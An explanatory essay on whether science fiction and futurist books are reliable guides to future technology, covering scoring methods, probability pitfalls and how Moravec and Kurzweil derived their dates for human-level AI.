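# Are science fiction and futurist books reliable guides to future technology?

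## What futurist books and science fiction are, and what a reliable guide would be

Science fiction and nonfiction futurism both describe technologies that do not yet exist. A science fiction writer tells a story in which such a technology is already in use, while a futurist argues that it will, or at least may, arrive. Both have described things that later went on sale and many that never did. Readers have long used both to picture the future, and some of the dates people now quote for advanced artificial intelligence come from a handful of futurist books. How far to trust these writers depends on what they were claiming and on what the reader wants to know, since it is much easier to name a machine that people may one day build than to predict the year they will build it.

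### The two genres

Nobody has found a definition of science fiction that satisfies most of its readers. Hugo Gernsback, the American editor who launched the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926, wanted romance "intermingled with scientific fact and prophetic vision", and thought posterity would credit such stories with leading the way to progress. In 1972 the critic Darko Suvin defined the genre by an imagined world that differs from the author's own by some new thing, a "novum", which the reader can reason about. His definition left out prophecy. Others add that the new thing must obey natural law, which excludes fantasy. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Definitions of SF* reviews these attempts and a dozen more, and finds no good reason to expect a workable one. For judging forecasts, it is enough to define science fiction roughly as fiction whose world contains some invention, discovery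 or social change that the author treats as possible.

Science fiction does not commit its writers to predicting the future. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction*, the most widespread false belief about science fiction is that it is a literature of prediction. Few of its writers have claimed to predict, and they mostly write about what could happen, often as a warning.

Nonfiction futurism consists of books and essays that argue, in the author's own voice, that certain technologies will or may arrive. The English novelist H. G. Wells worked in both forms and explained why he changed from one to the other. Fiction, Wells (1902), in the second edition of *Anticipations*, complained, "permits of no open alternatives". His own essays show what he meant. Writing about the motor roads of the future, he considered a surface like that of a cycle track, thought good asphalt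 more probable, and thought some quite new substance more probable still. The hero of a novel has to drive on one of them. (Asphalt mostly won, so Wells had the right list and the wrong favourite.)

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* points out that novelists can range more widely than futurists and include the unexpected, because nobody holds them to account for the details. The two genres also share authors and ideas. The historian Peter Bowler, in *A History of the Future*, warns against drawing too sharp a line between them, and describes Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come* as futurology thinly disguised as fiction. The overlap matters to Bowler because he is interested in what earlier generations expected. For a reader deciding whether to believe a predicted date, the distinction is more useful, because a futurist has vouched for the date and a novelist usually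 has not.

A technology forecast is a statement that a specific technical capability, or a specific level of use, will exist by a given time. An example is "By 2040 half of American homes will have a robot that can cook dinner." "Robots will transform the home" doesn't qualify because it gives no date and no specific capability or level of use. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, written for the United States government's science advisers, defines forecasts more broadly, to include predictions of a technology's characteristics and performance as well as its timing and spread. A futurist book may contain hundreds of forecasts or hardly any.

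### The books

Wells's *Anticipations* came out in 1901, first as magazine articles. He expected motor trucks, private cars that could travel three hundred miles in a day, roads closed to horses, and cities that would spread outwards as travel got faster. People in both science fiction and the academic study of the future count him as a founder.

In 1943 Ossip Flechtheim, a German refugee professor in the United States, coined the word "futurology" for what he hoped would be a new science of reliable prediction. After the Second World War forecasting became an organised trade, at first largely military. In the 1960s the hope of reliable prediction still attracted plenty of money. Time's *The Futurists* reported that General Electric had 200 scientists, economists and engineers contemplating the future in Santa Barbara, on a budget of more than $7 million a year. According to The Encyclopedia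 of Science Fiction's *Futurology*, reliable prediction proved impossible, and most serious practitioners now explore several "alternative futures" instead.

Arthur C. Clarke, a British science fiction writer with a physics degree, published *Profiles of the Future* in 1962. Most of the book was collected from magazines such as *Holiday* and *Playboy*, according to a Kirkus review from the time. Clarke expected advances such as the defeat of gravity and what the publisher Hachette's page for the book lists as "benevolent electronic brains". He was more modest in his introduction, which Arsov (2025) reproduces, writing that the book "does not try to describe the future". Yet he also drew up a chart of progress running to 2100.

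Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote *The Year 2000* (1967) at the Hudson Institute, a private research centre in New York. Kahn, who co-founded the institute, was a physicist and nuclear strategist, and Wiener was a sociologist on its staff. According to Time's *The Shape of Tomorrow*, they thought home computers, three-dimensional film and a four-day working week were probable by the end of the century. Their book also lists one hundred technical innovations. Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that a later panel judged about 45% of them accurate. *Future Shock* (1970), by the American journalist Alvin Toffler, was about the speed of change itself, which Toffler expected to outpace people's ability to adapt. It sold in the millions.

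Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about thinking machines in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He expected robots to match human intelligence before the middle of the twenty-first century. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for machines that read print aloud, makes a similar case in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and people to merge with their machines by about 2045. The "singularity" is a point at which AI has so far surpassed human minds that nobody can easily foresee what follows. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the 2005 book as the best case yet made that a singularity is plausible, though that does not amount to endorsing Kurzweil's dates.

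The reliability of these books matters now because people act on predicted dates for human-level AI. Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can, though authors define it differently. Public argument about when it will arrive often goes back to Moravec's and Kurzweil's books. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted it for 2029, which is now about three years away, and he kept to that date in 2024. A legislature that expects human-level AI in 2029 has reason to pass a law this session, while one that expects it in 2060 can wait for better evidence. A student choosing a profession faces much the same problem with less help.

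### What a guide can get right

A guide to future technology can be right about what people will build, when they will build it, or how sure to be, without being right about the other two. Suppose a book from 1960 had said, "By 1975 everyone in the rich countries will, without any doubt, carry a telephone in a pocket." This invented prediction is right about the device and how widely it would spread, but about 25 years too early, since mobile phones became common only around 2000. "Without any doubt" is also wrong, because it rules out any chance of error. A prediction that gave the pocket telephone a one in ten chance by 1975, and better than even odds by 2005, would have described the same device without misleading readers about the timing or how sure to be.

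How much the two errors matter depends on the reader. Someone who wondered in 1960 whether such a telephone was possible got a good answer, but someone who put their savings into a factory to make them in 1970 lost the money.

In 1901 Wells wrote that a successful aeroplane would fly "very probably before 1950". The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. His prediction was technically correct, with 46 years to spare, but a date that distant was easy to meet, and a general who had planned by it would have started decades late. A few pages later Wells wrote that his imagination "refuses to see any sort of submarine doing anything but suffocate its crew". German submarines sank thousands of ships in the First World War. Wells was well informed and made both predictions in the same chapter, but a reader in 1901 could not have told from the prose which one to believe.

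Predicting what people will do with a technology is harder than predicting what they will build. The short essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* names the human factor, what people will want to do with an invention, as the main difficulty in prediction. It also describes a separate pattern, in which a new technology strengthens the older one that people expected it to replace, and gives horses as an example. Many observers of the first railways expected trains to replace horses, but the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905 because passengers and goods had to get to the station. The railway case also calls for caution in scoring forecasts, because a forecaster in 1830 could have been entirely right about railways and wrong about nearly everything that followed from them.

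One reasonable view is that forecasts shouldn't be judged by accuracy at all. The National Academies chapter holds that a forecast succeeds if the decisions people base on it turn out better than they would have without it. This test suits scenarios, which are detailed accounts of one possible course of events, because a planner can use them as rehearsals without believing any of them. Kahn and Wiener defended their book partly as a way to be less unprepared. But the test is very hard to apply, since nobody can see what people would have decided without the forecast. It also gives little help to a reader whose decision depends on the date itself. If a plan works only if the machine arrives by 2029, the forecast has to be accurate to be useful.

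### How to keep score

The simplest measure of accuracy is the hit rate, which is the number of correct forecasts divided by the number that can be judged right or wrong. Suppose an author makes fifty forecasts. Ten are too vague to judge, and twenty of the other forty come true. The hit rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Counting the vague forecasts as misses would lower it to 40%, so the result depends on how they are treated. An author can also raise the hit rate by making many safe forecasts, such as that cars will still have wheels in 2040.

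Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their results, so that about 80% of the forecasts they give an 80% chance come true. Someone who makes ten forecasts at 90% confidence and gets five right is badly overconfident. If they had given each forecast a 50% chance, the same hit rate would have been perfect calibration. Some overconfidence is normal. According to a review that Muehlhauser cites, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of their answers to general knowledge questions of medium or greater difficulty are right 70% to 80% of the time.

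Luck also affects a forecaster's score. If ten independent forecasts each had a 90% chance of coming true, eight or fewer would do so about one time in four, so eight hits wouldn't discredit the forecaster. Five or fewer would come true about once in six hundred times. In practice, the forecasts in one book are seldom independent. An author who wrongly assumes that nuclear power will become almost free may get a dozen forecasts wrong as a result, so a bad score can be weaker evidence against the author than the number of misses suggests.

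A base rate is how often a given kind of forecast has come true, or a given kind of event has happened, in the past. Suppose that of 200 old forecasts that some household machine would be common within twenty years, 50 came true. The base rate is then 25%. Anyone who now gives a new household machine a 90% chance of becoming common that quickly should explain how it differs from the 150 that failed. People disagree about which past cases belong in the comparison, but it is usually safer to start from 25% and adjust than to start from the author's enthusiasm.

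A baseline is a simple prediction method whose results can be compared with a forecaster's. Suppose a futurist answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, but assuming every time that things will stay as they were last year gets 75 right. The reader would have done better using the baseline than listening to the futurist. Many published scores lack a baseline. Muehlhauser makes this complaint about the scoring of *The Year 2000*, noting that nobody in 1967 had polled other experts on the same hundred innovations, so it is hard to say how surprising the successes were.

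The forecast horizon is the number of years between a forecast and the date it refers to. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, and Kurzweil in 1999 looked 30. Hit rates are comparable only at similar horizons, because a person who is right 80% of the time about next year may do no better than chance about a generation from now. Long horizons also limit a forecaster's track record, since someone who starts at thirty, looks thirty years ahead and waits for the results before trying again will get perhaps two attempts in a lifetime.

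## Finding out what a text claims about the future

Anyone checking a prediction must first establish that somebody made one. A date in a novel may look like a date in a futurist's book, so it helps to begin with what authors have told readers about how to interpret such dates.

### What novelists say about prediction

In her introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, the American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin (1976) wrote, "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She said prediction was the business of prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists. Her novel is about people who have no fixed sex, but she did not expect humanity to become androgynous. It opens with a date, the "Ekumenical Year 1490–97", which she assumed no reader would believe. She was describing people as they already are, through a thought experiment in which the writer changes something and sees what happens.

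One of her examples is Philip K. Dick, who imagined that the Allies had lost the Second World War. Readers don't count this as an error, because Dick wasn't claiming that it had happened. A story set in the future can work in the same way, in which case its author isn't forecasting the inventions in it.

Le Guin did not claim this for the whole genre. She allowed that extrapolation (extending a present trend to see where it leads) is one element of science fiction, and Gernsback had openly asked his writers for prophecy. But most science fiction writers share her view. People routinely ask them for predictions anyway, according to Westfahl (2009).

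Isaac Asimov, the American writer best known for his robot stories, denied that he could foresee the future. His favourite evidence was *Everest*, a short story he wrote on 7 April 1953, which assumes that nobody will ever climb the mountain. Hillary and Tenzing climbed it in May, and the story came out in December. Readers would also be wrong to take his robots' "positronic brains" as an engineering claim. A forum post, *Asimov on science fiction*, summarises a 1965 essay in which he explained that he chose the term because he had recently learned of the positron, the electron's antimatter counterpart. When a positron meets an electron, the pair turn into gamma rays, so a positronic brain would quickly destroy itself.

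Clarke was much more willing to connect science fiction with prophecy. In the passages from *Profiles of the Future* that Arsov collects, Clarke doubts that more than one per cent of science fiction readers would make reliable prophets, but suggests that almost all reliable prophets would be readers or writers of science fiction. Suppose there are a million science fiction readers, of whom 10,000 are reliable prophets, and only 100 reliable prophets who neither read nor write it. Clarke would then be right, since 99 per cent of the prophets would be readers, but a science fiction reader picked at random would still be unreliable 99 times in 100. Clarke gave no count of either group. Even if true, his remark is advice to forecasters about what to read, not a reason to believe a particular book.

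Clarke also claimed a "direct hit" for the year in which his first novel, *Prelude to Space*, had a rocket first strike the Moon. In his joke about Everest, Asimov similarly treats a story's premise as a failed forecast. A fair reader has to count both as forecasts or neither. If authors may claim the dates that came true and dismiss the rest as fiction, their records will always look good. The safe procedure is to decide which statements count as forecasts before looking up what happened.

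### What each kind of writer owes the reader

A novelist has to keep the invented world consistent, give the characters something to struggle over, and make them human enough for readers to care about. A world can meet all these conditions and still be very unlikely. The need for conflict probably also affected which machines writers described. A robot can turn on its master, which gives a story more conflict than a payroll machine would. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, early writers were so taken with the dramatic possibilities of robots that they hardly noticed the computer.

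Futurists have different obligations from novelists because they want readers to believe them, and often to act. In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, a novelist says that science fiction writers admit to guessing, while futurists charge clients and tell them to change their business plans. To earn that fee, a futurist should supply a mechanism, a quantity, a date and reasons for thinking that the quantity will reach the necessary level by then. Suppose somebody in 2000 argued that electric cars would outsell petrol cars by 2030. The mechanism might be cheaper batteries, the quantity the price of storing a kilowatt-hour, and the reason a long record of falling prices. Readers could check in 2010 whether battery prices were falling fast enough, but a novel in which everybody drives an electric car gives them no such figure to check.

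Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future* recounts how Clarke discussed remote surgery in both an interview and a novel. In a BBC interview in 1964, he said he was "perfectly serious" that surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on the brains of patients in New Zealand. In his 1975 novel *Imperial Earth*, a character explains that a half-second delay would not spoil a conversation but might kill a patient during surgery. In 2001, a surgeon in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg, using a robot and a network that engineers had designed to keep the delay short. The novel described the engineering problem better, but Clarke made a prediction only in the interview, and it committed him to very little because "one day" has no deadline.

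### What detail does to probability

Each detail an author adds to an account of the future makes the whole account less likely to be true. If an account has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are true is about 11% (0.8^10). On average eight of them will come true, so the account may look impressive afterwards even though it probably got something wrong. Even if each detail were 95% likely, the chance of getting all ten right would be only about 60%.

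In a well-made story the details do affect one another. In general, the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given that A has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Under the conjunction rule, two things together are never more probable than either alone. If cheap household robots would make robot repair shops nearly certain, a forecaster who has already predicted the robots can add the shops and barely lower the forecast's probability. The addition can't raise that probability, because it is multiplied by the chance of shops given robots, which is never greater than one. If ten details, each 80% likely, would either all come true or all fail, the chance of all ten would be 80%, the same as the chance of one.

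People readily break the rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% of the students chose the second option. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students apparently judged how well each description fitted Linda, who sounded like a feminist but not much like a bank teller.

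Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. (The average here is a geometric mean, which keeps a few very high answers from dominating.) Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the combination is necessarily less likely. In a similar test, students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowned over 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and a 3.1% chance to a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake. The invasion and the earthquake each supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman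 suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are, and that the first, higher figure pulls up their estimate of the second.

Some psychologists object that the Linda experiment partly measures how people understand words. Next to the longer option, "Linda is a bank teller" can seem to mean that she is not a feminist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this doesn't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question. But people can avoid the error. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made it on one version of the Linda problem, and people also do better when the question is about numbers of people instead of probabilities.

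Readers of futurist books can set aside the details and judge the claim that remains. This applies to novels and to scenarios that planners take seriously, such as Kahn's "surprise-free projection" in the 1960s and the AI 2027 scenario of 2025. A vivid account of 2040 with named companies, a war and a cure for cancer may persuade a reader that human-level AI will exist by then. But the claim about AI alone is more probable than the whole account, even though it is duller to read.

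### Fictional evidence and good stories

Yudkowsky also criticizes arguing from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people reply more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He grants that nobody takes these for prophecies. His first objection is that a novelist has to settle every detail, while a forecaster can spread probability over several outcomes. He illustrates this with a story written like a forecast, in which a hero boarding an alien spacecraft carries a weapon that has a 30% probability of being a titanium sword, 20% of being an iron crowbar and 45% of being a black discus from Stonehenge. A real novelist would just pick the sword, and the reader couldn't tell whether the novelist thought it nearly certain or just liked swords.

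Yudkowsky also noticed that people treat films as historical cases. When someone suggests building a very intelligent machine, someone else objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He caught himself doing the same with a novel. In a discussion of brain implants, somebody cited a character from *Marooned in Realtime* whose implants had not made him especially powerful, and Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware. But the character is fictional, and his weakness shows only that the author chose to write him that way, possibly for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

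He also objects to the questions that films prompt. A journalist who asks whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* has already set aside nearly every possible future. Much of forecasting is reducing an enormous range of possibilities to a few that deserve attention, but in this case scriptwriters chose the possibilities, and they chose ones that would make a good film.

The argument is convincing against treating a plot as a precedent, but weaker against listening to a novelist who knows the subject. Nevil Shute, who spent many years as an aeronautical engineer, wrote about metal fatigue in aircraft in *No Highway* (1948), shortly before it caused several planes to crash. A reader in 1948 had good reason to take the danger seriously because Shute knew aircraft, and his warning would have been just as credible in a letter to a newspaper.

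In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a related error, which he calls "good-story bias". If films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will tend to overrate the futures that make good stories. Bostrom suggests that films rarely show humankind suddenly dying out, with no warning and no successors, because it would not be much fun to watch, though it may be much more probable than a band of heroes fighting off robot warriors. He advises giving dull possibilities somewhat more credence than they seem to deserve, and dramatic ones less. He presents the bias as a reasonable suspicion and does not measure it, so readers learn which way to adjust but not how far. A dull forecast can also be wrong, such as one in 1990 that drivers would keep finding their way with paper maps.

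### What fiction can add

Defenders of science fiction reply that it widens the range of futures people consider. Clarke called a critical reading of it "essential training" for anyone who wants to look more than ten years ahead. *One Crystal Ball, Slightly Used*, from the American science fiction writers' association SFWA, describes stories as "trial runs" that can help people decide which futures to steer towards. Planners who use scenarios as rehearsals work similarly. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *It's not about tomorrow, 1* (2021), they choose futures that usefully challenge people's understanding of the present. Despite their warnings, Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible.

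The defenders are right that people can't prepare for a possibility they have never thought of, and that a story may bring it to their attention. But they can't learn from the story how probable it is. Clarke himself wrote that science fiction writers had already described nearly everything that can happen. If so, an invention's appearance in a story is only weak evidence that it will arrive. Suppose writers have described 95% of the inventions that eventually arrive and 90% of those that never do. Someone who gave an invention a 50% chance of arriving, and then learned that it was in a novel, should raise the figure to about 51%.

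Yudkowsky thinks that fiction can narrow readers' imagination about the future, because they recall stories instead of thinking afresh. This seems truer of someone who has seen one famous film than of someone who has read a hundred stories that contradict one another. Clarke was recommending wide reading, and he stressed that it should be "critical".

### Authors who do both

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than human ones, and that those minds would create still more intelligent ones in even less time, until progress ran beyond human control. He thought this might begin with computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the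 brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the first such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge met most of a futurist's obligations. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which anyone could keep measuring. He gave definite years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for thirty years. He also described how his forecast could fail. If the brain was far more powerful than most researchers thought, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s and no machine ever to wake up.

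Even so, Vinge's prediction needs careful reading. In the abstract, he predicts that people will have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which is by 2023. In the body of the paper, he writes that he'll be surprised if the creation itself happens before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. Both could be true if people had the means in 2023 and succeeded in 2029. He also states flatly in the abstract that the human era will end soon afterwards, but later concedes that the singularity may not happen at all. "I'll be surprised" doesn't give a probability, because some people are surprised by an event that had a one-in-four chance, and others only by one that had a one-in-fifty chance.

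His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* describes a different future. Vinge (2005), in his notes for a talk at the USENIX conference, lists it under a scenario in which hardware and software settle into an equilibrium thousands of years before the story begins. He also says there that he has been "peddling" the singularity for a long time, and dates his first article on it to 1983. The 1993 paper suggests why a novelist might set that belief aside in fiction. Vinge said that writers who tried to describe the consequences of technology in earnest had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because superhuman minds would make everything beyond them unknowable. An author who wants human characters in the distant future has to keep those minds out of the story. Anyone who took the novel as Vinge's forecast would have concluded the opposite of what he argued in the paper.

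Kurzweil mixes argument and fiction in the same book. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains dated forecasts, but also conversations with Molly, an imaginary reader who in later chapters talks to him from the years he is forecasting. She returns in *The Singularity Is Near* in two versions, one from 2004 and one from 2104. The fair rule is to hold Kurzweil to what he asserts in his own voice and treat Molly's remarks as illustration unless he makes the same claim in the surrounding argument. Otherwise, readers could count her small talk as failed or successful forecasts depending on whether they already favor Kurzweil.

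A book's form can mislead readers about whether it is fiction or a serious forecast. Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) reads like a textbook. Rule Forty-Two's *Welcome to the Future* describes how Wells spent the first fifteen pages explaining that a friend had copied the text from a history book seen in dreams. In 1888 David Goodman Croly, a former newspaper editor, published a book of conversations between a "Sir Oracle" and various questioners. It looks like fiction, but Croly asked people to judge his predictions in the year 2000, so he can be held to all fifty-three of them.

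### Questions to put to a text

A few questions will usually establish what a passage claims:

- Is the author speaking, or a character? If a character, has the author made the same claim elsewhere in earnest?
- What exactly will exist, and how widely will people use it?
- By what date, and with what confidence?
- What will bring it about, and what could a reader measure in the meantime?
- How many separate things have to go right?

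Frederik Pohl's novel *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, which began as a magazine serial in 1965, is set in the twenty-sixth century. A man revived from the dead by doctors reads a briefing about the "joymaker", a device linked to a distant computer that serves as "telephone, credit card, alarm clock, pocket bar, reference library, and full-time secretary". The briefing calls it the owner's most valuable possession. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits Pohl with several hits, and he deserves credit for imagining this device. The description is specific enough to recognise, and a modern phone performs all six functions except that of the pocket bar. But the briefing is a document inside the story, so Pohl has not vouched for its contents. It gives no reasons and nothing that could be measured. It also gives no date apart from the setting, so a reader in 1965 could not have learned from it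 when to expect such a device. If the setting counted as a date, Pohl would have been wrong by about five centuries.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that he believed robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. He is speaking for himself, and the date is 2038. "Common" gives a rough level of use, but "believed" gives no probability, and judging whether he was right requires a test for "human intelligence". His reasons concern computing power, which is measurable. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's hardware.

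That estimate is separate from the claim about robots, because a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software. Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts". For Moravec to be right, the hardware has to arrive in time, somebody has to write software that makes it intelligent, and the resulting robots have to be cheap enough to become common. If a reader gives the hardware a 90% chance, and each later step a 70% chance given that the earlier ones succeed, the whole forecast has a chance of about 44%. These percentages are invented, and finding better ones means going back to how Moravec arrived at fifty years.

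## Checking how a date was derived: Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec and Kurzweil both got their dates by estimating how much computing a human brain does and then working out when a cheap computer would do as much. They published their figures, so readers can repeat the calculations. Changing some of their assumptions moves the date by a year or two and others by decades, and a few of the figures don't agree with one another.

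### Moravec's retina

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and he had spent years programming robots to see. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one such edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

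1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second,

which is a billion, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions a second, or a hundred trillion.

Moravec had reached other totals before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12. For *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. For *Robot*, he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. His reason for switching is sensible, but the switch raised his estimate tenfold without any new measurement of the brain.

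The neuron counts are also puzzling. In 1998 Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would make the total 10^12. To get 10^13 he must have used different counts in the 1980s or adjusted the result. The volume is a problem too, because Moravec describes the human retina as less than a centimetre square, while anatomists put its area at about eleven square centimetres. Using the anatomists' figure would cut his estimate for the whole brain by a factor of ten or more.

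Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it, which is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support for his figure. But nobody had measured what share of his brainpower Kasparov used. If the brain did a hundred times as much computing as Moravec estimated, one could just as easily suppose that the share was one part in 3,000.

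Moravec then reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. The computing power that a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 10^14 instructions a second before 2030.

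### The arithmetic of a date

Every calculation of this kind has the same form:

date = start year + doubling time × log2(target ÷ present level)

The log2 term is the number of doublings needed to reach the target. If the target is eight times the present level, log2(8) is 3, so with a doubling time of two years, the target is six years away.

Moravec wrote that AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Soon afterwards, his *Rise of the Robots* noted that a $1,600 laptop offered as much. His target of 100 million MIPS was 200,000 times higher, or 17.6 doublings. Cheap machines would reach it in about 2016 at 12 months per doubling, in 2024 at 18 months, and in 2033 at 24 months. His forecast of "before 2030" allowed progress to slow to about 22 months per doubling, so it was more cautious than the trend he had just described.

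The date is much less sensitive to the brain estimate than most people expect. The highest figure Kurzweil used for his dates, 2 × 10^16, is 2,000 times the figure in *Mind Children*, but that difference is only 11 doublings, or about 16 years at 18 months each. A mistake about the doubling time shifts the date more, because it applies to every doubling between now and the target. If the target is 30 doublings away, a forecaster who assumes each doubling takes one year when it takes two will predict a date 30 years too early.

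The forecast date also depends on the price of the machine. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks this whole way of forecasting. In it, Yudkowsky imagines a conversation in which Moravec says in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. Moravec himself recalls expecting 10^13 operations a second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. Both dates could come from the same curve. A $10 million supercomputer costs a thousand times as much, so it should reach that speed about ten doublings sooner, somewhere between 2000 and 2015. Several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did it with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. None of these machines was intelligent or available for work on robots.

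### Kurzweil's neurons and connections

Kurzweil counted parts. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, gives the brain 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform about 200 calculations a second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure, mainly because the two men were estimating different things. Kurzweil assumed that every connection between neurons works at full speed all the time and that a computer has to match all of it. Moravec asked how much computing an efficient program would need to do the same job as a cluster of about a thousand neurons. He accepted that his figure was probably too low for simulating the neurons themselves.

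In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power based on simulations of particular regions, including Moravec's estimate from the retina. They ranged from 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second. He adopted 10^16 to be conservative, and thought that copying a particular person's mind might take 10^19. Going from 10^14 to 10^19 takes nearly 17 doublings, or about 25 years if each takes 18 months. The predicted date therefore depends partly on whether a machine must only do what a brain does or must also do it in the same way.

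The hardware dates moved around much more than Kurzweil's brain estimate did:

| Written | Author | Brain estimate (operations a second) | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Moravec | 10^12 | a million linked chips, costing billions of dollars | about 1984 |
| late 1970s | Moravec | 10^12 | supercomputer | about 2000 |
| 1988 | Moravec | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1992 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | personal neural computer | 2012 |
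| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | before 2030 |
| 2001 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 of computing | about 2023 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 of computing | 2020, 2023 or 2025 |

Kurzweil's date of 2012 depended on an unusually fast doubling time. He started from a specialised machine by the Japanese company Ricoh that could process 128 million connections a second. His figure for the brain was about 150 million times higher, a gap of 27 doublings. He argued that the number of computing elements on a chip and the speed of each element would both double every 18 months, so power would quadruple in that time. At that rate, power would double every nine months and close the gap in 20 years. If power had only doubled every 18 months, the same calculation would have given 2033.

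The three dates in the last row all come from one book. Kurzweil's main chart has $1,000 of computing reaching 10^16 by 2025. He then brought this forward to about 2020 by allowing for specialised chips and idle computers on the internet. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives 2023. A five-year spread is small for a forecast made so far ahead, but anyone judging Kurzweil's hardware forecast should say which date they mean.

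### The law of accelerating returns

Moravec extended a price trend. Kurzweil (2001) also explained, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, why he thought the trend should continue and get steeper. He argued that people use each generation of technology to build a better one faster, and that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. In his account, any one method eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, but engineers then move to another. He counted five such methods in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

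He expressed the theory in a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

Together these give dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W, so knowledge grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. Kurzweil then added N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it also grows exponentially. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to N × V, which produces "double exponential" growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

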